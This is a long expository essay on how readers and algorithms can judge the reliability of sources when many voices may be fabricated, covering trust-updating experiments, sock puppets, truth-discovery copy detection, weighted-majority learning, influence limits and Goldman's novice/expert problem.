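People do seem to judge sources roughly in this way. In one of five experiments in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018), 99 people, mostly recruited through mailing lists at Lund University in Sweden, rated how convincing six claims were from 0 to 10. They then learned who had made each claim and rated it again. For example, some read that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough, then learned that the claim came from either a clinical nurse specialist or a drug addict. Reliable sources raised the ratings by 1.84 points on average, and unreliable sources lowered them by 0.72.

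Another 131 people rated the sources instead, before and after hearing the claim. An expected claim, such as that drinking plenty of fluids helps a cough, raised the source's rating by 0.45 points, and an unexpected one lowered it by 1.12. The participants were marking sources down for being surprising, since they did not know that the unexpected claims were false. People in the first experiment had given those claims an average of nearly 3 out of 10 before hearing who made them.

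Collins and colleagues repeated both experiments with 79 people in each, on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Three of the four effects appeared again: reliable sources raised belief by 2.23 points, unreliable ones lowered it by 1.73, and expected claims raised trust by 0.51. The loss of trust after an unexpected claim shrank to 0.2 points, with an interval for the change from −0.64 to 0.22, so it is unclear whether trust fell at all.

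The last experiment, with 416 people, included no mention of reliability. Participants imagined overhearing someone make an expected or an unexpected claim, then hearing the same person make a neutral one, such as that a new medicine called Fluentem can prevent heart attacks. They rated the neutral claim 0.64 points higher after an expected claim than after an unexpected one. A third group heard only the neutral claim, but comparisons with that group were inconclusive, so the experiment doesn't show whether expected claims increase trust or unexpected ones reduce it. In either case, a seller would do better to make an expected claim before a pitch than an unexpected one.

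Collins and colleagues found that belief in a claim fell after an unreliable source asserted it. They take this as support for Olsson's model, since a source no better than a coin toss should leave belief unchanged. But participants first rated the claims with no source attached, and may have assumed that they came from someone competent. Learning that the source was a drug addict would then lower the rating even for someone who thought his word was worthless rather than evidence of the opposite. The unreliable sources also differed in whether they had a motive to mislead. A conference paper with the same title (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2015) lists an oven salesperson on commission, who has such a motive, and a five-year-old with a toy weather station, who does not.

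### Trust without outside checks

*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares two ways of estimating how reliable a source is. A hearer can check the source's past reports against what happened, as makers of pregnancy tests do. If she can't, she can only judge how well the reports fit what she already believes, which psychologists call expectation-based updating.

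A simulated hearer followed Olsson's model and received ten reports on a single claim from a single source. She started undecided about the claim, with a mean trust of two thirds in the source. The source's true chance of being right varied from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, with a thousand runs for each combination of settings. A second simulated hearer gave every source a fixed reliability of 0.66.

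Revising trust made almost no difference to how accurate the hearer's beliefs were. When sources were well above chance, the hearer who revised her trust did slightly worse than the one who didn't. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019), in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, later described these results of their own as "disastrous". Merdes and colleagues also ran the same test with a version of Bovens and Hartmann's model that takes reports one at a time, and its accuracy was almost identical.

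Both hearers failed completely with sources that were usually wrong. Olsson's model allows for a constant liar, but a hearer who starts with mild trust never detects him. His first false report moves her belief towards the falsehood, so his second fits what she believes and her trust in him grows. A hearer who starts undecided about both the claim and the source avoids this only because no report ever changes her beliefs. The seller's poster on the forum is a constant liar of this kind, since it praises the supplement every time.

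Background knowledge helps somewhat. When the simulated hearer started out knowing how often claims of that kind were true, she judged her sources' reliability better, especially if such claims were nearly always true or nearly always false. Her beliefs became more accurate when the source was a liar, though large errors remained. With very good sources she sometimes did worse than the hearer with fixed trust, because her expectations were so strong that she practically ignored what she heard. Merdes (2018) concludes in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, the published code for the simulation, that the strategy fails systematically in unfavourable conditions and can help if background knowledge is accurate enough. A reader who already knows which supplements work can identify fabricated posters this way, but she has little left to learn from the forum.

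Judging sources by what they say also drives hearers apart. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2024), in *Knowledge through social networks*, simulated groups of 30 to 90 people who wanted only to be accurate. They counted a group as polarised if at least one member ended up almost certain that a claim was true and another almost certain that it was false. When people never talked to each other, no group polarised if trust was fixed, but some did if people revised their trust in a source according to how well its reports matched their expectations. Talking to one another made the polarisation worse. Von Sydow and colleagues trace the split to anti-reliability. Once a person leans towards the wrong answer, she can come to believe that sources reporting the right one are usually wrong, and then count their reports as evidence for her own view.

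### Problems the models leave open

Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model shows how a hearer ought to judge an unknown source. Adding a third type of source, one that always lies, to Bovens and Hartmann's model would not be enough, because hearers in Olsson's model fail to detect the liars it already includes.

The models also treat repeated reports differently. Users of the two-type model usually consider all of a source's reports together. A reliable source in this model never errs, so one that says yes, then no, then yes about the same claim cannot be reliable, and the hearer's belief in the claim returns to where it started. This penalizes an honest person who changes her mind and favors a seller whose posters never change their story.

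Olsson's model normally takes reports one by one, and the hearer's revised belief and trust become her starting point for the next. People have to proceed this way because they don't know what a source will say later, but it is not correct Bayesian reasoning. After the first report, the claim and the source's reliability are no longer independent, because if the claim is true the source is probably a good one. Treating them as independent makes the result depend on the order of the reports and can give the reports too much weight. Suppose a source asserts the same claim ten times to a hearer who starts undecided, with $\tau(x) = 2x$. If she updates after each report, she ends up more than 99.9% sure. If she considers all ten together, the odds are only 11 to 1, or 92%, because she still allows for the possibility that the source is consistently wrong.

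Considering everything together also has a drawback. Merdes and colleagues show that the hearer's initial trust in the source continues to affect her conclusion however many reports she hears, whereas in most Bayesian problems enough evidence eventually outweighs the starting opinion. A distrustful hearer, whose starting distribution is the mirror image with a mean of one third, would end up at 8% instead of 92% after the same ten reports. More reports would push the two hearers further apart. Each hearer's conclusion about the supplement therefore depends on how many of the posters she expected to be fabricated before she read the reports.

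To settle this, each hearer needs evidence from outside the poster. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2020), in *The Impact of Partial Source Dependence on Belief and Reliability Revision*, found that participants trusted a source less after it made an unlikely claim, and trusted it more again once other sources made the same claim.

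## Judging sources by whether they agree

Readers usually check a source against what other people say. If one poster on a joint-pain forum says that a supplement works, a reader may doubt both the supplement and the poster. If nine more posters say the same, she will probably think better of both. She is right to do so if the ten reached their views separately, but not if the seller wrote all ten posts.

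### Why independent agreement is strong evidence

The philosopher C. I. Lewis argued in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) that several rather unreliable witnesses can make a story highly probable if they tell it independently. A story can be wrong in many ways, so witnesses who make mistakes independently will seldom make the same one.

Suppose two people try to remember the last two digits of a number plate. Each is right only one time in five, and otherwise is equally likely to give any of the 99 wrong answers. Both give the right digits 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and both give the same wrong digits about 0.65% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 / 99). So when they agree, they are right 86% of the time, although each alone is usually wrong. If a third such witness agrees with them, the figure rises to 99%.

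Olsson stresses in *Against Coherence* (2005) that agreement supports a claim only if the witnesses are independent and each report is some evidence on its own. If witnesses guessed two digits at random, each would be right one time in a hundred. They would still agree now and then, but the digits they agreed on would be no more likely to be correct than any others.

Agreement also raises trust in the witnesses. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, one stranger's post raised the reader's belief in the magnets to 25% but cut her trust in him to 17%. If a second independent stranger makes the same claim, her belief rises to 50% and her trust in each stranger to 33%. With a third, the figures are 75% and 50%, and with a fourth, 90% and 60%. An honest source with surprising news can therefore recover lost trust when other independent sources report the same thing.

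*How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) simulated groups whose members varied in skill but answered independently and without a shared bias. The more closely a group's answers converged, the more accurate they were, whatever the mix of skill. Convergence was a weaker sign of competence than of accuracy. If everyone is about equally skilled, for example, someone in the minority has probably just had bad luck. In six experiments with 1,197 people in Britain, participants took agreement as a sign of both accuracy and competence, but less strongly when the informants shared a bias.

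The oldest result of this kind is the jury theorem of the French mathematician Condorcet, from 1785. If each juror is right 60% of the time and they judge independently, a majority of 11 jurors is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if 100 of the 101 jurors copy the other one, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Invented jurors do more harm. If an operator adds 30 of them to the 101 independent jurors, all voting for the wrong answer, the majority is wrong about five times in six.

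### Ten voices and one author

Agreement between sources is much weaker evidence when a reader cannot rule out that one author wrote them all. A source that is right 60% of the time, like each of those jurors, has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. If ten such sources independently assert a claim, they multiply its odds by $1.5^{10}$, about 58. If nine of them copy the tenth, together they multiply the odds by only 1.5.

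Now suppose the reader thinks there is a 99% chance that the ten are independent and a 1% chance that they are all one author, who is also right 60% of the time. The ratio is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.6^{10} + 0.01 \times 0.6}{0.99 \times 0.4^{10} + 0.01 \times 0.4} \approx 2.9.$$

A 1% suspicion that one author is behind all ten sources removes most of the evidence, because ten independent sources of this quality seldom all agree. Even when the claim is true, all ten assert it only about six times in a thousand, whereas one author with ten accounts can make them agree every time. So unanimity is evidence of a single author, and a reader who began at even odds on the claim should raise her suspicion from 1% to 62%.

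| Accounts that all assert the claim | Ratio if certainly independent | Ratio with a 1% chance of one author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 11.4 | 6.5 |
| 10 | 58 | 2.9 |
| 20 | 3,325 | 1.5 |

With this level of suspicion, the evidence is strongest at six voices, and each further voice weakens it. The reader can keep most of the 58 only by thinking a single author very unlikely. Even a suspicion of one in ten thousand reduces it to 42. The calculation also assumes that the suspected author is as honest as everyone else. If the author is a seller who would praise the supplement whether or not it worked, a 1% suspicion reduces the 58 to 1.6.

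A few denials can strengthen the case for a claim. If eight accounts assert the claim and two deny it, the reader can rule out an author who says the same thing through all ten. The two denials cancel two of the assertions, leaving a ratio of $1.5^6$, or 11.4, about four times that of the unanimous ten. But a seller who knows this can include two complaints to make fake reviews look independent. Community Notes, which adds context to posts on X, addresses this problem by looking for agreement among raters who usually disagree.

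### Sock puppets

Sybil identities are multiple identities that one party runs and that pass as separate people or organisations. Philosophers have mostly discussed one kind, sock puppets. In *Sock Puppetry in Online Communication*, Paterson (2024) defines a sock puppet as one of several pseudonymous identities that a person uses in the same conversation, expecting others to take them for different people. Like a single invented persona, sock puppets mislead people about who is speaking, but they also mislead them about how many people are speaking.

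People faked agreement between sources before the internet. Alexander Hamilton, one of the American founders, wrote newspaper essays as "Camillus". Two days after the second one appeared, he started another series in the same paper as "Philo Camillus", who praised Camillus extravagantly. Someone doing this online needs only a second account rather than a newspaper.

Paterson argues that sock puppets do particular damage online because readers there cannot easily check a stranger's credentials and rely instead on other people's reactions, such as likes, replies and votes. A puppeteer can supply all of these. In 2020, for example, BethAnn McLaughlin announced on Twitter the death of her friend, a Native American anthropologist with an active account. McLaughlin had invented the anthropologist, and had made the persona believable by chatting with it in public and describing things they had done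 together. Once other people trusted the persona, her apparent friendship with it made her look like an ally of Native Americans.

Paterson points out that platforms could prevent this without requiring real names, because readers need to know only which pseudonyms belong to the same person. In the ten-voice example, the reader could recover the full ratio of 58 without learning any names if she could be sure that there were ten authors.

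Paterson expects readers to get better at handling sock puppets with experience. That may be too hopeful, since puppeteers often give themselves away by mistake. The American politician Dean Browning, who is white, once posted from his own account that he was "a black gay guy". Software that keeps hundreds of personas separate can avoid this mistake, and a language model can give each persona its own style and history.

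### Algorithms that learn whom to trust from agreement

Computer scientists have tried to automate judging sources by agreement. Websites often contradict one another about simple facts, such as who wrote a book, and *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) reviews programs that work out which answer is right. These programs assume that an answer is probably true if reliable sources give it, and that a source is probably reliable if it gives true answers. A program can start by treating all sources as equally reliable and apply the two rules in turn until its estimates settle, so nobody has to tell it which sources are good.

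An early example is TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu (2007) presented in *Truth discovery with multiple conflicting information providers on the web*. It calculates the probability that an answer is correct as the chance that at least one of the sources giving it is right. It then calculates each source's trustworthiness as the average probability of that source's answers, and repeats both steps.

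*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) shows how copying defeats this method. In its example, five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Source A is right about everyone, while D and E copied from C and made some changes. A simplified TruthFinder starts every source at 60% trust. The last two rows of the table compare each source's trust after one round with the share of its answers that are true.

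| Researcher | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |
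| **Trust after one round** | 84% | 77% | 95% | 95% | 88% |
| **Answers that are true** | 100% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 20% |

A simple majority vote is wrong about DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. The program makes the problem worse by trusting C and D most, which gives their errors more weight in the next round. TruthFinder reduces the combined weight of sources in case some are copies, but Dong and colleagues found that it still accepted all of C's answers. In a simulated web where four in five sources were copiers, methods that weighed sources by accuracy but ignored copying did worse than a simple vote.

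If an operator invented most of the sources, the program would therefore accept some false answers, rate the invented sources as reliable and the honest ones as unreliable, and use those ratings on other questions, including some where the honest sources are in the majority. A learner that can check some claims for itself can still succeed when most sources are false, but truth discovery has only the sources' answers.

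### Catching copies by their mistakes

Dong and colleagues fix the method by looking for errors that sources share. A shared error, such as a misspelt name that two reporters both print, points to copying because the sources can't have agreed on it by both being right.

Let $w$ be the chance that a source's own answer is wrong, $k$ the number of possible wrong answers and $q$ the chance that a copier copies a given answer. The chance that two sources give the same wrong answer is

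$$\frac{w^2}{k} \ \text{ if they are independent, and } \ q\,w + (1-q)\frac{w^2}{k} \ \text{ if one copies the other.}$$

With $w = 0.2$, $k = 100$ and $q = 0.8$, these come to 0.0004 and 0.16. So each shared mistake multiplies the odds of copying by 400, each shared truth multiplies them by only 1.2, and each disagreement divides them by five.

Finding the copiers depends on knowing which answers are true, and vice versa, so the program estimates both in turn. It has to allow for copying from the start, because otherwise copied errors win the first vote and are then treated as shared truths. In the example, it at first gives an 87% chance that A and B depend on each other, because they share three answers. Once those answers look true, the figure falls to 18%, while C, D and E remain almost certain copies. Their repeated answers then count for much less, and the program gets everyone right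 except Carey. When it also weights sources by accuracy, it gets Carey right too, and its final accuracy estimates for the five sources are 97%, 61%, 40%, 40% and 21%, very close to the true values.

The fix also works on real data. Dong and colleagues took 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookshops and checked the author lists for 100 books against their covers. A simple vote was right for 71 of the books, TruthFinder for 83 and their best method for 89.

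Their test of deliberate falsification is more worrying. They set groups of fake sources against 25 others, only five of them independent, and had every fake give the same false answer to one question. If the fakes copied one another exactly, even 1,000 of them could not make the program accept the falsehood. If they copied only half of their answers and made up the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough if the fakes copied 80% of the answers of one that was right on every other question. Changing many answers at once was usually harder. It took more than 700 of these accurate fakes to change five answers, but no more than 100 of the half-copying kind to change fifty.

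These tests used database entries that no language model had rewritten. Rewording alone would not defeat the method, since it compares only answers. But an operator can also ask a language model to vary the details. With the settings above and a one-in-five starting chance of copying, the estimated odds of copying are only about 1 in 20,000 for two accounts that share one falsehood and differ on nine other questions.

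Copying is even harder to detect in forum posts, because they have few answers to compare. Two bookshops may list hundreds of the same books, but two strangers writing about the supplement each describe their own knees. Their posts share only praise for the supplement, which honest customers would also share if it worked. Copy detection therefore suits large collections of facts about the same things and is of little use against ten short testimonials.

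### Whether people discount dependent sources

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people notice when agreement comes from a single source. Their 240 participants read invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four optimistic articles that each cited a different expert, and another read four that all cited the same expert. Both groups also read one pessimistic article. A third group read one article on each side. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief that the economy would improve was 15 points higher in the four-expert group than in the third group, and 13 points higher in the one-expert group than in the third.

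The participants could mostly pick out the experts' names afterwards, so they had not simply overlooked the repetition. The gap between four experts and one was again tiny, 1 to 3 points, when the writers were students with no expertise and when participants had to recall the experts before giving their opinion. In another experiment, half the participants first said that articles with different sources would be more believable. In this half, four experts raised belief by 20 points and one expert by 14. The difference was not statistically significant, but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

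Some of this may be reasonable. If several journalists choose to quote the same economist, they may know that she is good. Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues (2025) report in *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* that people often explain their judgements this way. But this reasoning does not justify giving one economist the same weight as four, and it does not apply at all when one operator wrote all the articles.

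Connor Desai and colleagues also found that repeating one expert's view eventually stops making people more confident. They showed 132 people up to ten mock social media posts from different news outlets in favour of genetically modified crops. The posts cited either different experts or the same expert in different words. Confidence rose equally at first, but after about four supporting posts it levelled off for the single expert and kept rising for the different ones. A second experiment, with posts against the crops, gave a similar result. People differ in whether they make this distinction. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd* (2025), 78 American adults each judged 60 real claims, and most ignored whether the people who agreed had used the same sources. Connor Desai and colleagues report that only 23% consistently preferred independent agreement.

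Sources can also be partly dependent, for instance because they had the same teachers. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch (2018), in *Partial source dependence and reliability revision*, asked 100 people how likely a stock market crash was within six months. The average answer was 29%, and it rose to 65% after three economists each said they were completely certain of a crash. Participants then learned that all three had studied at the same school and used the same models. The average fell to 55% if the school had an excellent reputation and to 32% if it had a bad one. The larger fall partly reflects doubt about the economists' competence, so the 10-point drop is the better measure of how much people discount shared training.

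People seem to understand independence better than they apply it. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2025), in *Impact of sequential reports with different source dependencies*, asked 465 people to judge whether a warehouse fire was arson. After reading one investigator's report, most preferred to hear next from an investigator who hadn't seen it over one who had. But when they read reports from both, each changed their minds by about the same amount. The design may partly explain this, since everyone read both reports and had to imagine not having read the other.

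In all these experiments, the participants could see or were told what the sources had in common. A reader facing sock puppets doesn't have that information, and the puppets can imitate the most persuasive kind of agreement, which is agreement among separate eyewitnesses. In their last experiment, Yousif and colleagues used news reports of a bear at a high school. Four articles citing one student who had seen the bear raised belief by only 4 points, so people do discount repetition when they know there is a single eyewitness. Four articles citing four different students raised it by 23 points, more than the four experts had raised belief about Japan's economy. Ten invented customers who each describe their own recovery look to the reader like ten eyewitnesses.

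## Judging sources by checked track records

A reader who can't tell whether ten apparent customers are really one seller can still wait and see who turns out to be right. An operator can give its accounts any style and life story, but it can't make a false forecast come true. A track record, meaning a source's past claims compared with what turned out to be true, is therefore much harder to fake than plausibility or agreement. Mathematicians have proved that someone who keeps such records can learn from a pool in which almost every source is lying.

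Knee pain is a poor test case because it comes and goes by itself. Suppose instead that a farmer reads a forum where 1,000 accounts predict every evening whether it will rain the next day. One of them is always right, but she doesn't know which.

### Following the weighted majority

Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, study a learner in the farmer's position. For each of a series of yes-or-no questions, she hears a prediction from every source in a pool, gives her own answer and then finds out the truth. Their sources are computer programs, but the mathematics is the same for people. They assume nothing about how the sources choose their answers, so the results hold even if an enemy controls nearly the whole pool and knows the learner's method.

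The simplest method is to go with the majority of the accounts that have never been wrong. Whenever the farmer makes a mistake, at least half of those accounts made it too, and she drops them. After one mistake at most 500 accounts are left, after two at most 250, and after nine only the perfect one. She will therefore make at most 9 mistakes, however long she goes on. Adding 999,000 fakes, for a total of a million accounts, raises the limit by ten, to 19. In general, the limit for $n$ accounts is $\log_2 n$, rounded down.

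Agreement among fakes does little damage here, though it does a lot when a reader has nothing to check. If 999 accounts all tell the same lie, they fool the farmer once, and she then drops them all. To fool her nine times, the operator must let about half of its remaining accounts tell the truth each time.

If $k$ accounts are always right, the limit falls to $\log_2(n/k)$, which depends only on the fabricated share. The farmer makes at most 3 mistakes if nine accounts in ten are fabricated, and at most 6 if 99 in 100 are. On the joint-pain forum, that same share of nine in ten made a single message almost useless as evidence.

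Real forecasters sometimes err, and dropping them at the first error would soon leave nobody. Littlestone and Warmuth's weighted majority method cuts their influence instead. Every account starts with a weight of 1, the farmer follows the side with more total weight, and when she makes a mistake she halves the weight of every account that was wrong. At least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so each mistake reduces the total to three quarters of what it was, or less. If the best account has erred $m$ times, its own weight is still at least $(1/2)^m$, and the total can't be smaller than that. So if the farmer has made $M$ mistakes,

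$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^m \le n\left(\tfrac{3}{4}\right)^M, \quad \text{which gives} \quad M \le 2.41\,(m + \log_2 n).$$

If the best of 1,000 accounts errs ten times, she makes at most 48 mistakes. With a million accounts, she makes at most 72.

The factor of 2.41 matters when even the best account is mediocre. If that account is wrong three days in ten, the formula guarantees only that the farmer will be wrong no more than about seven days in ten, which is worse than tossing a coin. Littlestone and Warmuth's solution is for her to pick one account at random each time, with chances in proportion to the weights. If she also cuts the weight of a mistaken account by less than half, her expected rate of mistakes in the long run can come as close as she likes to that of the best account.

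### What the guarantee assumes

For weighted majority to work, the farmer has to learn the right answer every time from a source the operator doesn't control. She can do this by looking out of the window. A reader who wants to know whether a supplement works would need a clinical trial, and would probably hear about the results from other people. If the seller also supplies the reports of those results, a reader using weighted majority will learn to follow the seller.

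The method also counts all mistakes equally. A limit of 19 mistakes is reassuring to someone who makes thousands of small decisions, but an operator may need to cause only one. Its accounts can forecast the weather honestly for a year and then lie on the day before the harvest.

Accounts must also keep the same names over time. A good account can go bad, for example when its owner sells it, and Littlestone and Warmuth give a version of their weighted majority algorithm that handles this. The learner stops cutting an account's weight once it falls below a fixed fraction of the average, so an account that erred in the past can regain influence quickly when the most reliable account starts to fail. Each time the most reliable account changes, the learner makes extra mistakes, and their number grows with the logarithm of the number of accounts.

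New accounts are a worse problem, because the basic method assumes a fixed pool. Weights only go down, so an account with a perfect record never has more weight than a new one. An operator who registers two new accounts every day can therefore outvote the perfect account indefinitely.

### Making newcomers earn their influence

One repair is to give later arrivals smaller starting weights. Littlestone and Warmuth do this for an endless list of programs, and one of their schemes gives the program in place $i$ a weight of $1/(i(i+1))$. The weights add up to 1, and those after place $i$ add up to $1/(i+1)$, which is $i$ times the weight of program $i$. Suppose the farmer assigns these weights to accounts in order of registration and drops any account at its first error. Then even billions of accounts registered after the tenth can outvote it at most ten times without help from earlier ones.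 But an honest account that registers after a million fakes starts with only about a trillionth of the total weight, and later arrivals could outvote it a million times.

Resnick and Sami designed the influence limiter, described in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, for websites that predict which items a user will like. It gives every new rater the same small amount of influence, which grows as the rater's ratings improve the predictions. Each time somebody rates an item, the system records how far the rating moved its prediction for the user. If the user later rates the same item, the system checks whether the earlier rating made the prediction more or less accurate. The harm a rater can do with its next rating, measured as added prediction error, never exceeds the good it has done so far plus a small constant $c/n$. An operator with $n$ fake accounts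 can do at most $c$ of harm in total.

This also stops a seller from earning trust with platitudes. Ten sensible remarks about ice and stretching barely change a prediction that was already right, so they earn almost no influence. Copying an established rater earns little for the same reason. An operator can still gain influence by being useful and then abuse it, but has to do about as much good as harm. As with weighted majority, the limit applies to total error, not the money at stake, so a seller could earn influence with honest ratings of cheap ice packs and use it to promote one expensive supplement.

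To limit the harm from fakes, the system ignores part of what honest newcomers know. Resnick and Sami prove that the information it discards from each honest rater is at most proportional to $\log(n/c)$. If a site that tolerates $c = 10$ units of harm prepares for $n = 1{,}000{,}000$ fakes instead of 1,000, this limit becomes about two and a half times as large. It grows slowly because raters gain influence in proportion to the influence they already have, so an honest rater's influence compounds.

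They also prove that no method can do much better. An operator's accounts can guess at random, and nobody can tell a lucky guesser from an informed rater until both have rated many items. Any system that limits the harm from $n$ fakes must therefore discard, in the worst case, an amount of information that also grows as $\log(n/c)$. If the number of fakes is unlimited, the system has to ignore everybody. Track records therefore work only where something limits the number of identities. Even there, honest newcomers are trusted less because of the fakes, which economists call the social cost of cheap pseudonyms.

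These methods calculate influence for one user, or for a group that receives the same recommendations. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, by Paul Christiano, extends them to a community whose members must repeatedly decide whether to interact. His protocol limits the damage each malicious user can do, and each honest user's losses don't depend on the number of users. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share one system.

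### Learning from data that is mostly false

The farmer gets her answers one day at a time, but often a learner has many reports at once and can check only a few. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) ask what a learner can work out when a fraction $\alpha$ of the reports are honest and the rest may be anything, including reports written by someone who has seen the honest ones.

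Suppose there are 1,000 reports of how much a supplement reduced pain, on a scale from 0 to 10. Real patients wrote 250 of them and improved by 1 point on average. The seller invented the other 750, in three groups of 250 with average improvements of 3, 5 and 7 points, and scattered the scores around each average just as the real scores are scattered around theirs. No method can tell from the reports alone which of the four groups is real, because the data would look exactly the same if the real patients had improved by 7 points and the seller had invented the other three groups. This can happen whenever honest reports make up half of the total or less.

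But the reader can still narrow the answer down to four candidates. Charikar and colleagues show that, in general, a learner can produce a short list of answers, one of which is close to what she would have got from the honest data alone. The length of the list depends on $\alpha$ and not on the number of reports. They call this list-decodable learning. It works because fakes near the truth can't mislead her much, while fakes far from it form clusters of their own. When a quarter of the reports are honest, there is room for only four separate clusters as large as the honest one.

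The reader can then use a little verified data to pick out the right answer, an approach Charikar and colleagues call semi-verified learning. If she knows one real patient well and has watched that patient improve by about a point, she can discard the other three candidates. The number of verified reports she needs grows only with the logarithm of the length of the list, so a list of a million candidates takes roughly ten times as many reports as a list of four.

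These results also require the honest and verified reports to be independent draws from the same population, so a seller who slips one invented patient into the verified set can ruin the method. The guaranteed error for an average grows as honest reports become rarer, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the fraction of reports that are honest. With one honest report in a hundred, the guarantee is only to within about ten times the scatter among the honest reports, ignoring smaller factors. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that the inaccurate lists from earlier methods also made semi-verified learning inaccurate, and that the best achievable accuracy was still an open question.

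### Many raters and one checker

Reviews are harder to learn from than pain scores because each reviewer judges different things. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, consider a manager who wants to find, say, the best tenth of a large collection of items. She assigns each rater some items at random and rates a few items herself. A fraction $\alpha$ of the raters are reliable. The others may collude and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

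Reliable raters rank items in roughly the same way, so they form one large cluster. At most $1/\alpha$ clusters of that size can exist, and the manager keeps the one that best matches her own ratings. Two raters have rarely judged the same item, so the method can't compare them directly. Instead, it fills in the missing ratings using the simplest overall pattern that fits the ones it has.

The manager needs her own ratings if reliable raters are a minority. The operator could create raters who behave exactly like the reliable ones but with the items shuffled, so that they praise the bad supplements as consistently as the reliable raters praise the good ones. Without her own ratings, she couldn't tell which group was reliable.

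The amount of checking doesn't grow with the number of raters. To find a set whose average quality is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible, where $\beta$ is the share of items she wants, the manager needs a number of ratings proportional to

$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha\beta\epsilon)}{\beta\epsilon^2}.$$

Increasing the number of raters from a thousand to a million doesn't add to her work if the reliable share stays the same. If the operator's raters cut that share from one half to one twentieth, her work rises by less than half when she wants the best tenth to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. So one careful checker, or an institution that runs spot checks, could in principle serve any number of readers.

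The raters must do much more work. The number of ratings each must give is proportional to $1/(\beta\alpha^3\epsilon^4)$, so the same fall in the reliable share multiplies their work by a thousand. Even when half the raters are reliable, the formula gives 800,000 ratings per rater for the settings above, before multiplying by an unstated constant. Steinhardt and colleagues say this is probably more than necessary, but as it stands the theorem shows how the work grows and does not provide a practical method.

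The method also needs reliable raters who make independent errors and mostly agree with the manager about which items are better. She must assign the items. On a shopping site, reviewers choose what to review, so an operator can send all its accounts to one product. The manager should do her own rating last so the operator can't adapt to it.

### Claims that laypeople cannot check

In all these methods somebody eventually finds out the truth about at least some claims. A patient who hears two specialists disagree about surgery usually has no such chance. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might use to choose between them:

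- the arguments each expert gives,
- how many other experts agree with each,
- what other experts think of them, including their qualifications,
- whether they have interests or biases that might distort their views,
- their track records.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five. He argues that laypeople can use them, even though they seem unable to judge an expert's past answers, because they can sometimes check a claim later that they couldn't judge when it was made. Few people can work out today whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will know. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose an engine problem can tell that the car starts again after the mechanic's repair. Once laypeople have identified a few experts this way, they can extend their trust to the people those experts train or recommend.

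Easy fabrication affects the five very differently. Goldman distinguishes following an argument, where the layperson checks the premises and reasoning herself, from judging how well someone argues. Following an argument works as well as ever, because a sound argument is sound whoever wrote it, but laypeople can seldom do it on technical subjects. Goldman gave some weight to an expert who answers every objection while the rival fails to, and much less to speed and smoothness, which a skilled debater can fake. A language model can now write fluent answers to every objection on behalf of an invented expert, so laypeople can learn little from judging the performance.

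Agreement among experts is as easy to fake as agreement among customers. Goldman warns that a guru's blind followers add no evidence beyond the guru's own claim, and an operator can now invent the followers too. Qualifications are still useful evidence if a reader can confirm them with an organization she already knows to be real, since an operator can invent the university as well as the professor.

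Evidence that a source has an interest in its conclusions is as good a reason for doubt as it ever was. Goldman cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug company funding. The absence of a visible motive used to be a reason for trust, but an operator can now invent experts who all appear to be paid by charities.

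A track record is reliable evidence only if the layperson, or someone she trusts, watched it build up. An operator with 1,024 accounts can have them answer ten yes-or-no questions in every possible way. One account will get all ten right, and the operator can delete the others. The farmer is safe from this because she has followed the whole pool from the start, but a reader who meets only the remaining account sees a perfect forecaster. That reader can protect herself by counting only what the account gets right after she finds it, and by preferring hard questions. Goldman notes that a doctor choosing among tens of thousands of medicines is unlikely to find the right one by luck. To be sure that one account guessed correctly twice in a row among 10,000 options, an operator would need 100 million accounts.

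*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, questions whether laypeople who face conflicting experts can reliably reach a better justified judgement. Goldman admits that his solution is only partial, since a juror, for example, has no opportunity to look up the records of the experts who testify.

### Cognitive islands

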